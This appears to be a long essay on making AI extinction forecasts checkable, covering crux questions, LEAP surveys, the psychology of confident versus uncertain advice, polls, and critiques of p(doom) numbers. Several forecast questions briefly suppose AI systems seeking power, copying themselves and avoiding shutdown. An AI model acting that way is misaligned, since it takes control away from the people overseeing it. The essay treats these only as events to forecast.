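The value of a question is the distance after a yes multiplied by the chance of a yes, plus the distance after a no multiplied by the chance of a no. The value of learning whether AI will cause extinction is −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p), where p is a person's current probability that it will. Dividing the first value by the second gives the share of her uncertainty that she should expect the question to remove. A question scores low if its answer would hardly change her probability of extinction, or if she is almost sure what the answer will be.

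The experts gave extinction an average probability of about 17%. They found these questions the most informative:

| Event | Average chance of it | Average change in extinction risk if it happens | Uncertainty the question removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, no AI system is both generally capable and aligned | 46% | × 1.5 | 14.7% |
| By 2070, AI spending is high, experts find alignment very difficult, and politicians pay too little attention to safety | 19% | × 4.2 | 10.2% |
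| By 2040, machines match human intelligence | 60% | × 1.4 | 4.2% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 54% | × 1.4 | 3.0% |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work | 37% | × 1.9 | 1.3% |

Most of these questions resolve too late to help a listener today. On average, the questions with a 2030 deadline would remove only 0.63% of the experts' uncertainty, compared with 5.9% for those with later deadlines.

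Superforecasters cared more about visible harm. Their top question was whether, by 2050, AI would kill more than a million people without anyone intending it, and the world would then fail to reduce the risk of a repeat. A yes answer would multiply their probability of extinction by 23 on average, but they gave that answer only a 6% chance.

Only four to eight people in each group rated each question, so one person's answers could change the rankings. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance to AI systems shutting many people out of money, voting or work by 2030, but would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if that happened. That answer put the question first among the superforecasters' 2030 questions.

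McCaslin and colleagues also asked the superforecasters about popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The superforecasters found popular questions about AI-made films and chess-playing language models practically useless for predicting extinction. But the comparison overstates the advantage of the interview questions, because the researchers had selected most of them for high ratings, partly from the same superforecasters, and had chosen the other questions for their popularity.

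### Why the sceptics and the worried stayed apart

If people disagreed about extinction mainly because they expected different things to happen by 2030, resolving a few cruxes could soon settle much of the argument. In April and May 2023, Hadshar and her colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such cruxes in an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and proposing cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31.

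A group of sceptics and a group worried about AI forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk began to get from politicians and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4.

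Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for 2030 also explain little of it. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who trusted demonstrations more than theory, while the worried group would be reassured if years of AI progress passed without one. But the median pair of opponents could expect the answer to narrow their disagreement only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

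A single question can settle a large disagreement, though Hadshar and her colleagues suggest that no one question is likely to narrow such a disagreement much, because otherwise people would already disagree less. Two people could both put the risk at 40% if some event happens and 1% if it doesn't, while one gives the event a 90% chance and the other 5%. Their overall estimates would be about 36% and 3%, and learning whether the event happens would remove their whole disagreement. The participants couldn't find a question like that because they disagreed about what the events would mean for extinction, as well as how likely the events were.

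The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would lead to a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

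The sceptics tended to reason from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. They are unlikely to learn from any event due by 2030 which comparison suits AI better. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following peers could be a sensible way to learn from other people's evidence, but it doesn't help if everyone is waiting for someone else to change their mind first.

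People in other fields also tend to keep their original views in adversarial collaborations. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

### A dated public record

Listeners may not notice when forecasters change their minds unless there is a record of what they said before. The Forecasting Research Institute has kept one through its LEAP surveys since June 2025 and plans to continue them monthly through 2028. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies. Panellists also explain their forecasts, and wrote 1.7 million words doing so in the first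 three surveys.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that questioning the same people repeatedly may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. If a survey recruits new people each time, its median may move only because different people answered.

In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question for the first time, nine months after asking it. It asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both averages rose by less than half a level, but 15% of participants moved up by more than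 a level and 11% moved down by more than a level.

LEAP can also expose mistakes quickly. In the same survey, panellists forecast the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. With more than seven months left in the year, both medians already looked too low.

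The panel has also made dated forecasts of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines catastrophe as the tournament did, as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. The median expert gives this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. By 2031, listeners should have a fair idea which scenario was closer, and the institute can ask the experts again to see whether their estimates have changed accordingly.

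The same survey shows how hard it is to define an event. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute decided that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. A newspaper could reasonably have reported that the event had happened.

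LEAP's published summaries give results for groups, so they can't show whether one named executive or campaigner has been consistent. But a speaker can publish her own answers to the panel's questions. If she fears that AI will soon build better AI, for example, she could start with the questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

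### Checking a promised revision

Maya, an invented researcher at an AI company, puts the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2050 at 15%. As a crux, she chooses an event that LEAP also covers: an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. She gives it a 40% chance of happening by the end of 2028 and says that such an incident would raise her probability of extinction to 25%.

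These numbers already determine what she must believe if the incident doesn't happen. Call that probability x:

0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × x = 15%

A speaker who would raise her probability of catastrophe after an incident must, to be consistent, lower it if no incident happens. Suppose her probability is now 15%, she gives the incident a 40% chance, and she would move to 25% if it happened. Her probability without an incident must then be about 8.3%. If she said she would stay at 15% without one, her overall probability now would have to be 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 15% = 19%.

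By McCaslin and colleagues' measure, this crux would remove about 6% of Maya's uncertainty, nearly ten times the average for the 2030 questions that the experts rated. Some other cruxes would make her promise nearly useless. For example, she could say that she would raise her estimate to 90% if AI killed a million people by 2028, and give that event a 0.1% chance. If it didn't happen, she would only have to lower her estimate from 15% to 14.9%, and nobody could tell whether she had changed her mind.

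In January 2029, a listener can find out whether the incident happened and look up Maya's latest number. If it happened and she still says 15%, she may have a good explanation, such as a breakthrough in alignment, so one missed revision proves little. But she should already have allowed for the chance of such news when she chose 25%. If she publishes ten cruxes and never makes any of the decreases she promised, each time because of some new reason for alarm, listeners should doubt that she believed the lower numbers.

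Probabilities can also change a lot for unrelated reasons. Seven of the superforecasters in McCaslin and colleagues' study gave their probability of extinction again several months later, before any of the cruxes had resolved. One had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, perhaps because of events in the meantime or because working through the scenarios had changed their minds. Listeners could easily fail to distinguish Maya's promised rise to 25% from changes like these. She should update her numbers regularly, so that listeners can compare those from shortly before the incident with those from afterwards. Nobody yet knows how well people keep such promises. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking their own participants when the questions begin to resolve in 2030.

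Keeping the promise wouldn't prove that Maya was sincere. An insincere campaigner could publish the same numbers and revise them on schedule, but he would risk having to announce a fall to 8.3%, which would hurt his campaign. If he had also exaggerated the chance of the incident, and privately thought it was 10%, he would see a 90% chance of having to make that announcement.

Listeners can also score her 40% forecast. In LEAP's survey, the median expert gave such an incident a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying these gives a rough 16% chance by 2031. An incident by the end of 2028 would therefore favour Maya's forecast over the experts' by at least 2.5 to 1. No incident by then would favour the experts' forecast by about 1.4 to 1 or a little more. Either result would be evidence about her judgment of AI accidents, but she could predict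 those well and still be wrong about whether they lead to extinction.

Sceptics can make the same kind of promise. Hadshar and her colleagues give the example of a sceptic at 1% who finds a crux with a 20% chance of happening. He would move to about 3.4% if it happened and 0.4% if it didn't. The crux would remove about 9% of his uncertainty, a larger share than Maya's would remove of hers, even though his probability would change less. If he says instead that nothing before 2030 could change his mind, listeners can check that too.

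### "My p(doom) is 15%", written out

Maya could replace her one-line answer with this statement:

> As of 7 October 2026, I give a 15% probability that AI will cause human extinction, meaning a world population below 5,000, by the end of 2050. AI counts as the cause if the deaths would have been extremely unlikely without it. Any number from 5% to 30% would seem reasonable to me. My 15% allows for laws that governments may pass. I give a 25% chance that by 2030 the US and China will have a treaty in force that limits the training of the most powerful AI. My probability of extinction is 6% with the treaty and 18% without it. I give a 75% chance that AI able to do every job better than people will arrive by 2050, and a 20% chance that it will cause extinction by then if it arrives. I think the risk from weaker AI is negligible. I give a 40% chance that an AI-driven incident will kill at least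 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2028, using LEAP's definition. I expect to raise my 15% to 25% if that happens and to lower it to about 8% if it doesn't. I said 20% in June 2024 and 10% in May 2025, and my reasons are on my website. I work for an AI company and own about $500,000 of its shares.

The treaty, the arrival of advanced AI and the incident give three ways of dividing up the same 15%, and a listener can confirm that each adds up. Each item also helps with a different check and costs Maya something:

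| Item | What it helps to check | What it costs the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Meaning | She can't claim that a smaller disaster proves her right |
| Date | Meaning; accuracy once the date passes | She can't keep postponing the disaster |
| Condition on policy | Meaning; accuracy of the treaty forecast | She has to take a public position on what governments will do |
| Range | Sincerity, by showing how definite her credence is | She sounds less authoritative and is harder to quote |
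| Component probabilities | Accuracy of the forecast of advanced AI; sincerity, weakly, through consistency | Critics have more numbers to attack |
| Crux | Accuracy within about two years; sincerity, weakly | She may have to reverse herself in public |
| Revision history | Sincerity; accuracy of past forecasts | Her old mistakes stay visible |
| Declared interests | Sincerity | She loses privacy and gives opponents an easy line of attack |

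Hubinger's post already included the event and the date, and his employer is public. He could add an upper limit to "above 10%", his probability that superintelligence arrives within the decade, and a few sentences describing one crux.

Maya gives 6% with a treaty and 18% without one, but she may think the treaty itself would cut the risk by less than two-thirds. She may expect governments to sign only if AI develops slowly enough for them to negotiate, in which case some of the difference comes from the slower development. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as a known flaw in conditional forecasts, because people who ask for them usually want to know what a policy would cause. To answer that, Maya would have to estimate the risk in two worlds that differ only in whether the treaty exists.

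If Maya said that anything from 1% to 90% seemed reasonable, she could later claim that almost any new number agreed with her first answer. Listeners can ask how the incident would change each end of her range. If it would change neither, it isn't a crux for her.

All of this takes time, and busy people may not do it. McCaslin and colleagues found that experts were willing to give interviews but much less enthusiastic about rating the resulting questions. The team now recommends developing only one or two questions per interview, and a speaker could start with one good crux.

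Some of an employee's reasons may also be confidential. If Maya moved from 10% to 15% because of an unpublished test at her company, she could publish the date of the change, but her employer might not let her explain it.

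## How do listeners respond to forecasts they cannot check?

Maya's long statement gives listeners more to check than "my p(doom) is 15%", but they may not find it more convincing. It contains a range and several admissions that she could be wrong. Most listeners will never check whether the incident happened or whether her numbers add up, so they will judge the statement partly by how she sounds.

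Psychologists have studied what makes advice convincing, mostly using claims that can be checked, often quite soon, such as those about share prices, road accidents and unemployment. Their results therefore apply to forecasts of extinction only by analogy.

### Sounding sure and sounding exact

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme judgments. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. In two of them, an adviser's confidence also affected how knowledgeable the students thought the adviser was.

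If people treat forecasts about AI the same way, they will give too much credit to very high and very low numbers. Yampolskiy, who says 99%, and LeCun, who says "effectively zero", will both sound as if they have worked out the answer, while someone who says 10% will sound unsure. But the students probably had no opinion about the stocks beforehand, whereas many people who hear that AI will almost certainly kill them already think it won't, so they may decide that the speaker is a crank.

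Exact figures can also make a speaker seem more confident. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes experiments that Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer published in 2014. Participants thought that someone who answered "2,611 miles" was more confident than someone who answered "2,600 miles". In a second experiment, 163 participants guessed the prices of goods, as on the television show *The Price Is Right*. Audience members suggested prices such as $60 or $63, and the participants then chose audience members to advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who had suggested more exact prices. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* warns that a charlatan could use false precision to seem like an expert.

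By analogy, Carlsmith's 13.5% may sound better informed than Hubinger's "above 10%", though Carlsmith got it by multiplying four rough estimates.

Zhang and Schwarz (2013) describe their earlier experiments, in which more precise statements stopped influencing people when they had reason to question the speaker's expertise, trustworthiness or willingness to cooperate. They argue that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to be only as exact as the evidence allows, and learn nothing from the extra digits if they don't think the speaker is following that rule. A listener who suspects Anthropic of fear marketing would probably be no more impressed by 12.7% than by "about 10%".

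### After the speaker makes a mistake

Confidence can make speakers less credible if they turn out to be wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on how people judge witnesses. In one, 103 participants considered conflicting testimony about a car accident from a confident witness and an unsure one. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the unsure witness more credible.

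In two later experiments by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, participants again chose between opposing witnesses. They trusted witnesses who had been confident when right and hesitant when wrong. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed.

This check on overconfidence works poorly for extinction, because someone who is 99% sure that AI will kill everyone by 2100 can keep saying so for decades before anyone can prove them wrong. But participants in the traffic study didn't know the truth about the accident either. They judged the witnesses' accounts of it by a mistake they knew the witnesses had made on a smaller, unrelated matter. Listeners could likewise judge a commentator's long-range forecasts by his mistaken certainty in 2022 that no AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This gives some hope that short-range forecasts will make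 people more careful about long-range ones, though the study used an invented case and few participants.

*Psychology of advisor choice*, a thesis chapter, notes that people who receive objective feedback can use it to learn which advisers to trust. In 2021, Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung reported evidence that people who get no feedback come to trust advisers who agree with them, especially on questions where they feel confident. This is a sensible method for people who are usually right, since a good adviser will usually agree with them. But on extinction, where listeners get no feedback, it could lead both worried and sceptical listeners to trust experts who share their view, and to become surer of it without learning anything about AI.

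### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Speakers may exaggerate their confidence because they expect listeners to judge them less favourably if they express doubt. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) tested this expectation across 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice about an uncertain event and then forecast it themselves. Participants judged confident advisers more favourably than advisers who said they were "not sure". But they didn't dislike advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who called one event "more likely" than another.

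Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports that when participants chose between advisers, most were inclined to choose the one whose advice included uncertainty, but they disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably". In later studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) added confidence intervals (ranges likely to contain the answer) to an adviser's estimates. In all but one study, participants were more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own when it came with an interval, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

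These results suggest that a speaker who states a probability of 10% can be as persuasive as one who claims certainty. Hinton's remark that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" is closer to "not sure" and may lose him some listeners, even if it is the most accurate thing he said.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, measured trust directly. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One version of the unemployment text gave the number of unemployed as an estimated 1,484,000. Another added a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third added only that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower. Across the three topics, average trust in the number was 4.52 out of 7 without any mention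 of uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the verbal warning. The drop for the range was small enough to be due to chance.

van der Bles and colleagues then combined four experiments with 4,249 participants in total. They expressed the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary:

| Type of uncertainty | Fall in trust in the number | Fall in trust in the source |
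|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Verbal warning | 0.55 | 0.21 |

A difference of 0.15 is small. If trust follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader who saw only the number would trust it more than one who also saw the range about 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. If the second reader saw the verbal warning instead of the range, the figure would be about 65%.

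The researchers also ran an experiment on the BBC News website. Some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw the same number with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, the range made no significant difference to trust in the number or in the statisticians behind it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for COVID-19 statistics, with 10,519 participants. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it didn't lower trust in the source.

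In one experiment, reporting a fall in unemployment as "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" didn't significantly reduce trust, but giving the range without the 116,000 did. By analogy, Maya does well to say 15% before adding that anything from 5% to 30% seems reasonable. Halving or doubling the width of the range didn't significantly change how uncertain participants found the number. Maya's listeners might therefore react to "5% to 30%" much as they would to "1% to 90%", although the second range is almost uninformative.

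The analogy has limits, because all these numbers described the present or recent past. Official statisticians can calculate a range from the size of their sample, while Maya's range comes from her judgment. The BBC's readers also began with a high opinion of the statisticians (5.44 out of 7), which few AI companies could expect.

### Beliefs that nobody can refute

People might even find a belief more attractive because it cannot be checked. Friesen, Campbell and Kay (2015) argue in *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability* that people sometimes benefit from holding religious and political beliefs that no evidence could refute, because a belief can support an identity or worldview as well as describe the facts. In two of their experiments, thinking of a matter as untestable led religious people to hold their beliefs more strongly and political partisans to criticise their opponents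 more harshly.

They also studied how people respond to unwelcome facts. According to The Psychologist, participants treated same-sex marriage and child-rearing as matters for evidence when the facts were on their side, and more as matters of opinion when the facts were against them. Friesen and Campbell say it feels great to know that no one can prove you wrong.

These experiments concerned beliefs that people already held strongly. Someone hearing Hubinger's 10% for the first time has no such belief to defend, so the results give little reason to think that the number appeals to them more because they can't check it. The results may apply better to committed campaigners and sceptics. If AI causes no serious accident by 2030, a campaigner could say that only superintelligence was ever dangerous, while a sceptic faced with several accidents could say that they have nothing to do with extinction.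 Either reply might be correct, but listeners should be suspicious if the speaker used to cite accidents, or the lack of them, as evidence for their own side.

### Failed predictions and false alarms

Forecasts of catastrophe that come with a date eventually expire. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) studied forecasts of apocalypse from climate change. According to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), they collected 79 predictions going back to the first Earth Day in 1970, and all 48 that had expired by the end of 2020 were wrong. Many of the forecasters had never admitted any uncertainty about the date.

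Any list of expired predictions of apocalypse contains only failures, because nobody would be left to compile it if one had come true. The failures still count heavily against forecasters who were certain of the date. Survival until 2036 would be only weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate, but many people would probably remember him as having predicted that AI would kill everyone by then.

Rode and Fischbeck argue that extreme forecasts can be counterproductive. Their collection can't show that failed forecasts reduced anyone's credibility, because it records predictions and the attention they received online, but not what listeners believed before and after. Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller online presence, and scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists did, so the most visible forecasters may be among the least qualified.

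This can be true even though Gaertig and Simmons found that people don't mind uncertain advice. Their participants had to read the advice they were given, while people online choose what to read and share. A forecaster who says "5% to 30%" may keep her readers' trust but have far fewer readers than one who says "by 2030". Rode and Fischbeck recommend that forecasters regularly make smaller, short-term forecasts and state the uncertainty in them, so that people can learn how much to trust a forecaster before the big predictions matter.

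Tornado warnings provide better evidence of how false alarms affect behaviour, because the same communities receive them repeatedly. Roughly three in four American warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that those in areas with more false alarms killed and injured more people, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false alarms was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) surveyed residents and found that people were less likely to protect themselves in counties with a higher share of false alarms.

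In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual share of false alarms didn't predict whether residents took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were more common were more likely to act on a warning. Residents also had little idea of the actual rate in their county, which makes it harder to explain how that rate could have changed their behaviour.

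The casualty figures are the more worrying evidence, because deaths don't depend on what people tell a researcher. But areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the analysis missed, so the question is still open. This evidence doesn't justify assuming that a few failed predictions about AI will make everyone stop listening. Tornado warnings also expire within the hour and people can follow them by going to the basement, whereas most forecasts of AI catastrophe won't expire for years and acting on them could mean halting an industry.

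### Experiments with warnings about AI

A few researchers have tested messages about AI itself. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, examined the complaint that talk of extinction makes people forget the harm AI is already doing. According to DIZH, a digitalisation programme run by Zurich's universities, they conducted three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw different portrayals of AI's risks, and even those who saw dramatic warnings remained highly concerned about present problems.

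The large number of participants makes this good evidence that a warning of extinction doesn't make readers worry less about other problems. It is weaker evidence about whether the warnings reduce newspaper coverage of other stories or take up legislators' time, which is also part of the complaint.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives. To find out which messages get people to act, the researchers tested several on 1,063 respondents. The paper concludes that concern rises more readily when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. A message can raise concern, however, without making anyone think extinction is more likely. The lead authors work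 for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, so they have practical experience of the problem but also a stake in the answer.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of being unable to check a forecast. Friesen and his colleagues came closest by varying whether a belief seemed testable, but they studied faith and politics rather than forecasts. A researcher could test this by showing all participants the same engineer's forecast, for example a 10% chance that her company will lose control of an AI model by the end of 2027. Half the participants would read that independent inspectors will publish what happened, and the other half that the company's records will stay secret. Any difference in how much the two groups believed her would be due to whether they thought the forecast could be checked. The researcher could then vary whether the engineer says 1% or 40%, and whether she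 owns shares in the company or has just given them up.

### What the public told pollsters

Polls show what people were willing to say about extinction before and after the warnings of September 2026, though they can't show why people believe what they do. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. MarketingProfs reports the answers of 1,110 people to a similar YouGov question in late 2024. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo that asked 1,770 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument.

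Two polls followed Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's post. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the results. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September.

| Date | Answer | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | YouGov |
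| Nov–Dec 2024 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI may end the human race | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| October 2025 | Very or somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% | SmarterArticles |
| May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |
| 13–15 September 2026 | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or poses a significant or moderate risk of it | 63% | The Blaze |
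| Released 30 September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

The figures in this table halve in early 2026 and then more than double, but they don't show that belief in extinction changed that much, because the pollsters asked different questions and one surveyed only registered voters. A commenter on the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* points out that "how concerned are you" is ambiguous. Respondents could take it to mean how likely they think extinction is, or how they feel about it given that likelihood. A mother who gives extinction a 1% chance might truthfully say she is very concerned. Quinnipiac asked only whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, which is weaker still.

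Some respondents probably had no definite probability in mind. In the October 2025 poll, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Android Central (2025) reports that 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. The two shares add to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents gave both answers. The answers don't strictly contradict each other, but few people could have had a worked-out view that included both.

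Polls that repeat the same question are a better guide to change. YouGov (2025) found that concern about AI ending the human race had risen since March of that year, well before Coxon resigned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, found the largest change since 2023 among liberals, whose share concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In Politico's poll, 17% of both Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, but 26% of Harris's voters and 17% of Trump's saw a "significant" risk.

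People who call extinction likely don't necessarily make it a priority. In The Argument's survey, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. SmarterArticles makes a similar contrast with the 85% of chatbot users who find chatbots helpful. These people may still believe what they told the pollster, just as Hubinger may mean what he says without quitting. One person's decision to stop using a chatbot would have almost no effect on the risk, and a voter may think that no candidate would do anything about it.

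LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports an Opinium poll in which almost one in four Britons said that warnings had led them to use AI less or stop using it. These are people's own explanations, and nobody compared their actual use before and after the warnings.

The pollsters asked about trust, not about whether Hubinger, Coxon or the executives meant what they said. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% have a lot. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that the companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people in Britain say they aren't fans of the AI giants.

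A person who distrusts AI executives could dismiss their warnings as marketing or their reassurances as a cover-up. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the executives, so at least 47% must be in both groups. Most people who distrust the executives are therefore worried about the danger themselves, though the results don't show whether they think the executives are worried too.

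## Does it matter whether the number can be verified?

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, but a minister can't set policy by distrusting everyone. She has to decide how much weight to give a number like Hubinger's 10%, knowing she may never find out whether he believes it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think she should give it none. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024, they argued that forecasts of extinction from AI are "far too unreliable to be useful for policy". They republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, adding that the estimates had become no more rigorous. Their objection would apply even if every speaker were sincere. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone,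 and Narayanan advises the LEAP surveys.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from releasing open models, it limits the freedom of everyone who would have used them, so it must be able to explain to them why it thinks the danger is so great. A tipster at the Kentucky Derby owes nobody such an explanation for his odds. A forecaster could try to justify her estimate with similar past events, a theory, or her own record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction.

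An insurer estimates a driver's risk from a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as accidents among drivers in the same city. Choosing a different set might change the estimate by 20%, which is good enough for insurance. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

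A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to wipe out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can use physics to extrapolate to the large ones. We have no such theory for AI, because the outcome depends on what people invent and how governments act, as well as on physics. People worried about AI can agree with this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers, finds no standard method for calculating p(doom).

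That leaves the forecaster's record. Suppose someone who has called many elections correctly announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Few people would believe her, because skill at predicting elections has little to do with predicting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of AI extinction.

They also argue mathematically that records can't reveal exaggerated forecasts of rare events. Suppose forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports them exactly. G does the same, except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. To have a 95% chance of F outscoring G, a tester would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

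These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so luck swamps the small difference between them. They would also give identical answers to 99 questions in 100. If a tester gave both the same questions and counted only those on which they differed, about a thousand would be enough under the Brier score. Gross exaggeration is easier still to catch. Suppose a forecaster says 1% for each of 300 unrelated events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. She should expect about three of them to happen, and if her forecasts were right, the chance of none happening would be

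0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A tester can therefore find out whether someone habitually overstates rare risks such as dam failures, but not whether she overstates the risk of extinction from AI, since she may be good at estimating one and bad at estimating the other. The example of the aliens is the better argument.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe that AI can change the world, and a high p(doom) seems to have become a way for those who work on safety to show commitment. They also claim that logarithmic scoring pushes an unsure forecaster towards the top of her range, because someone who says zero and is wrong receives an infinite penalty. But as they write in a footnote, her expected score is best if she reports the average. If she thinks 0.01% and 10% are equally likely to be right, she should say about 5%,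 which correctly summarizes her uncertainty even though it may look alarmist.

### Replies from Hickman and other readers

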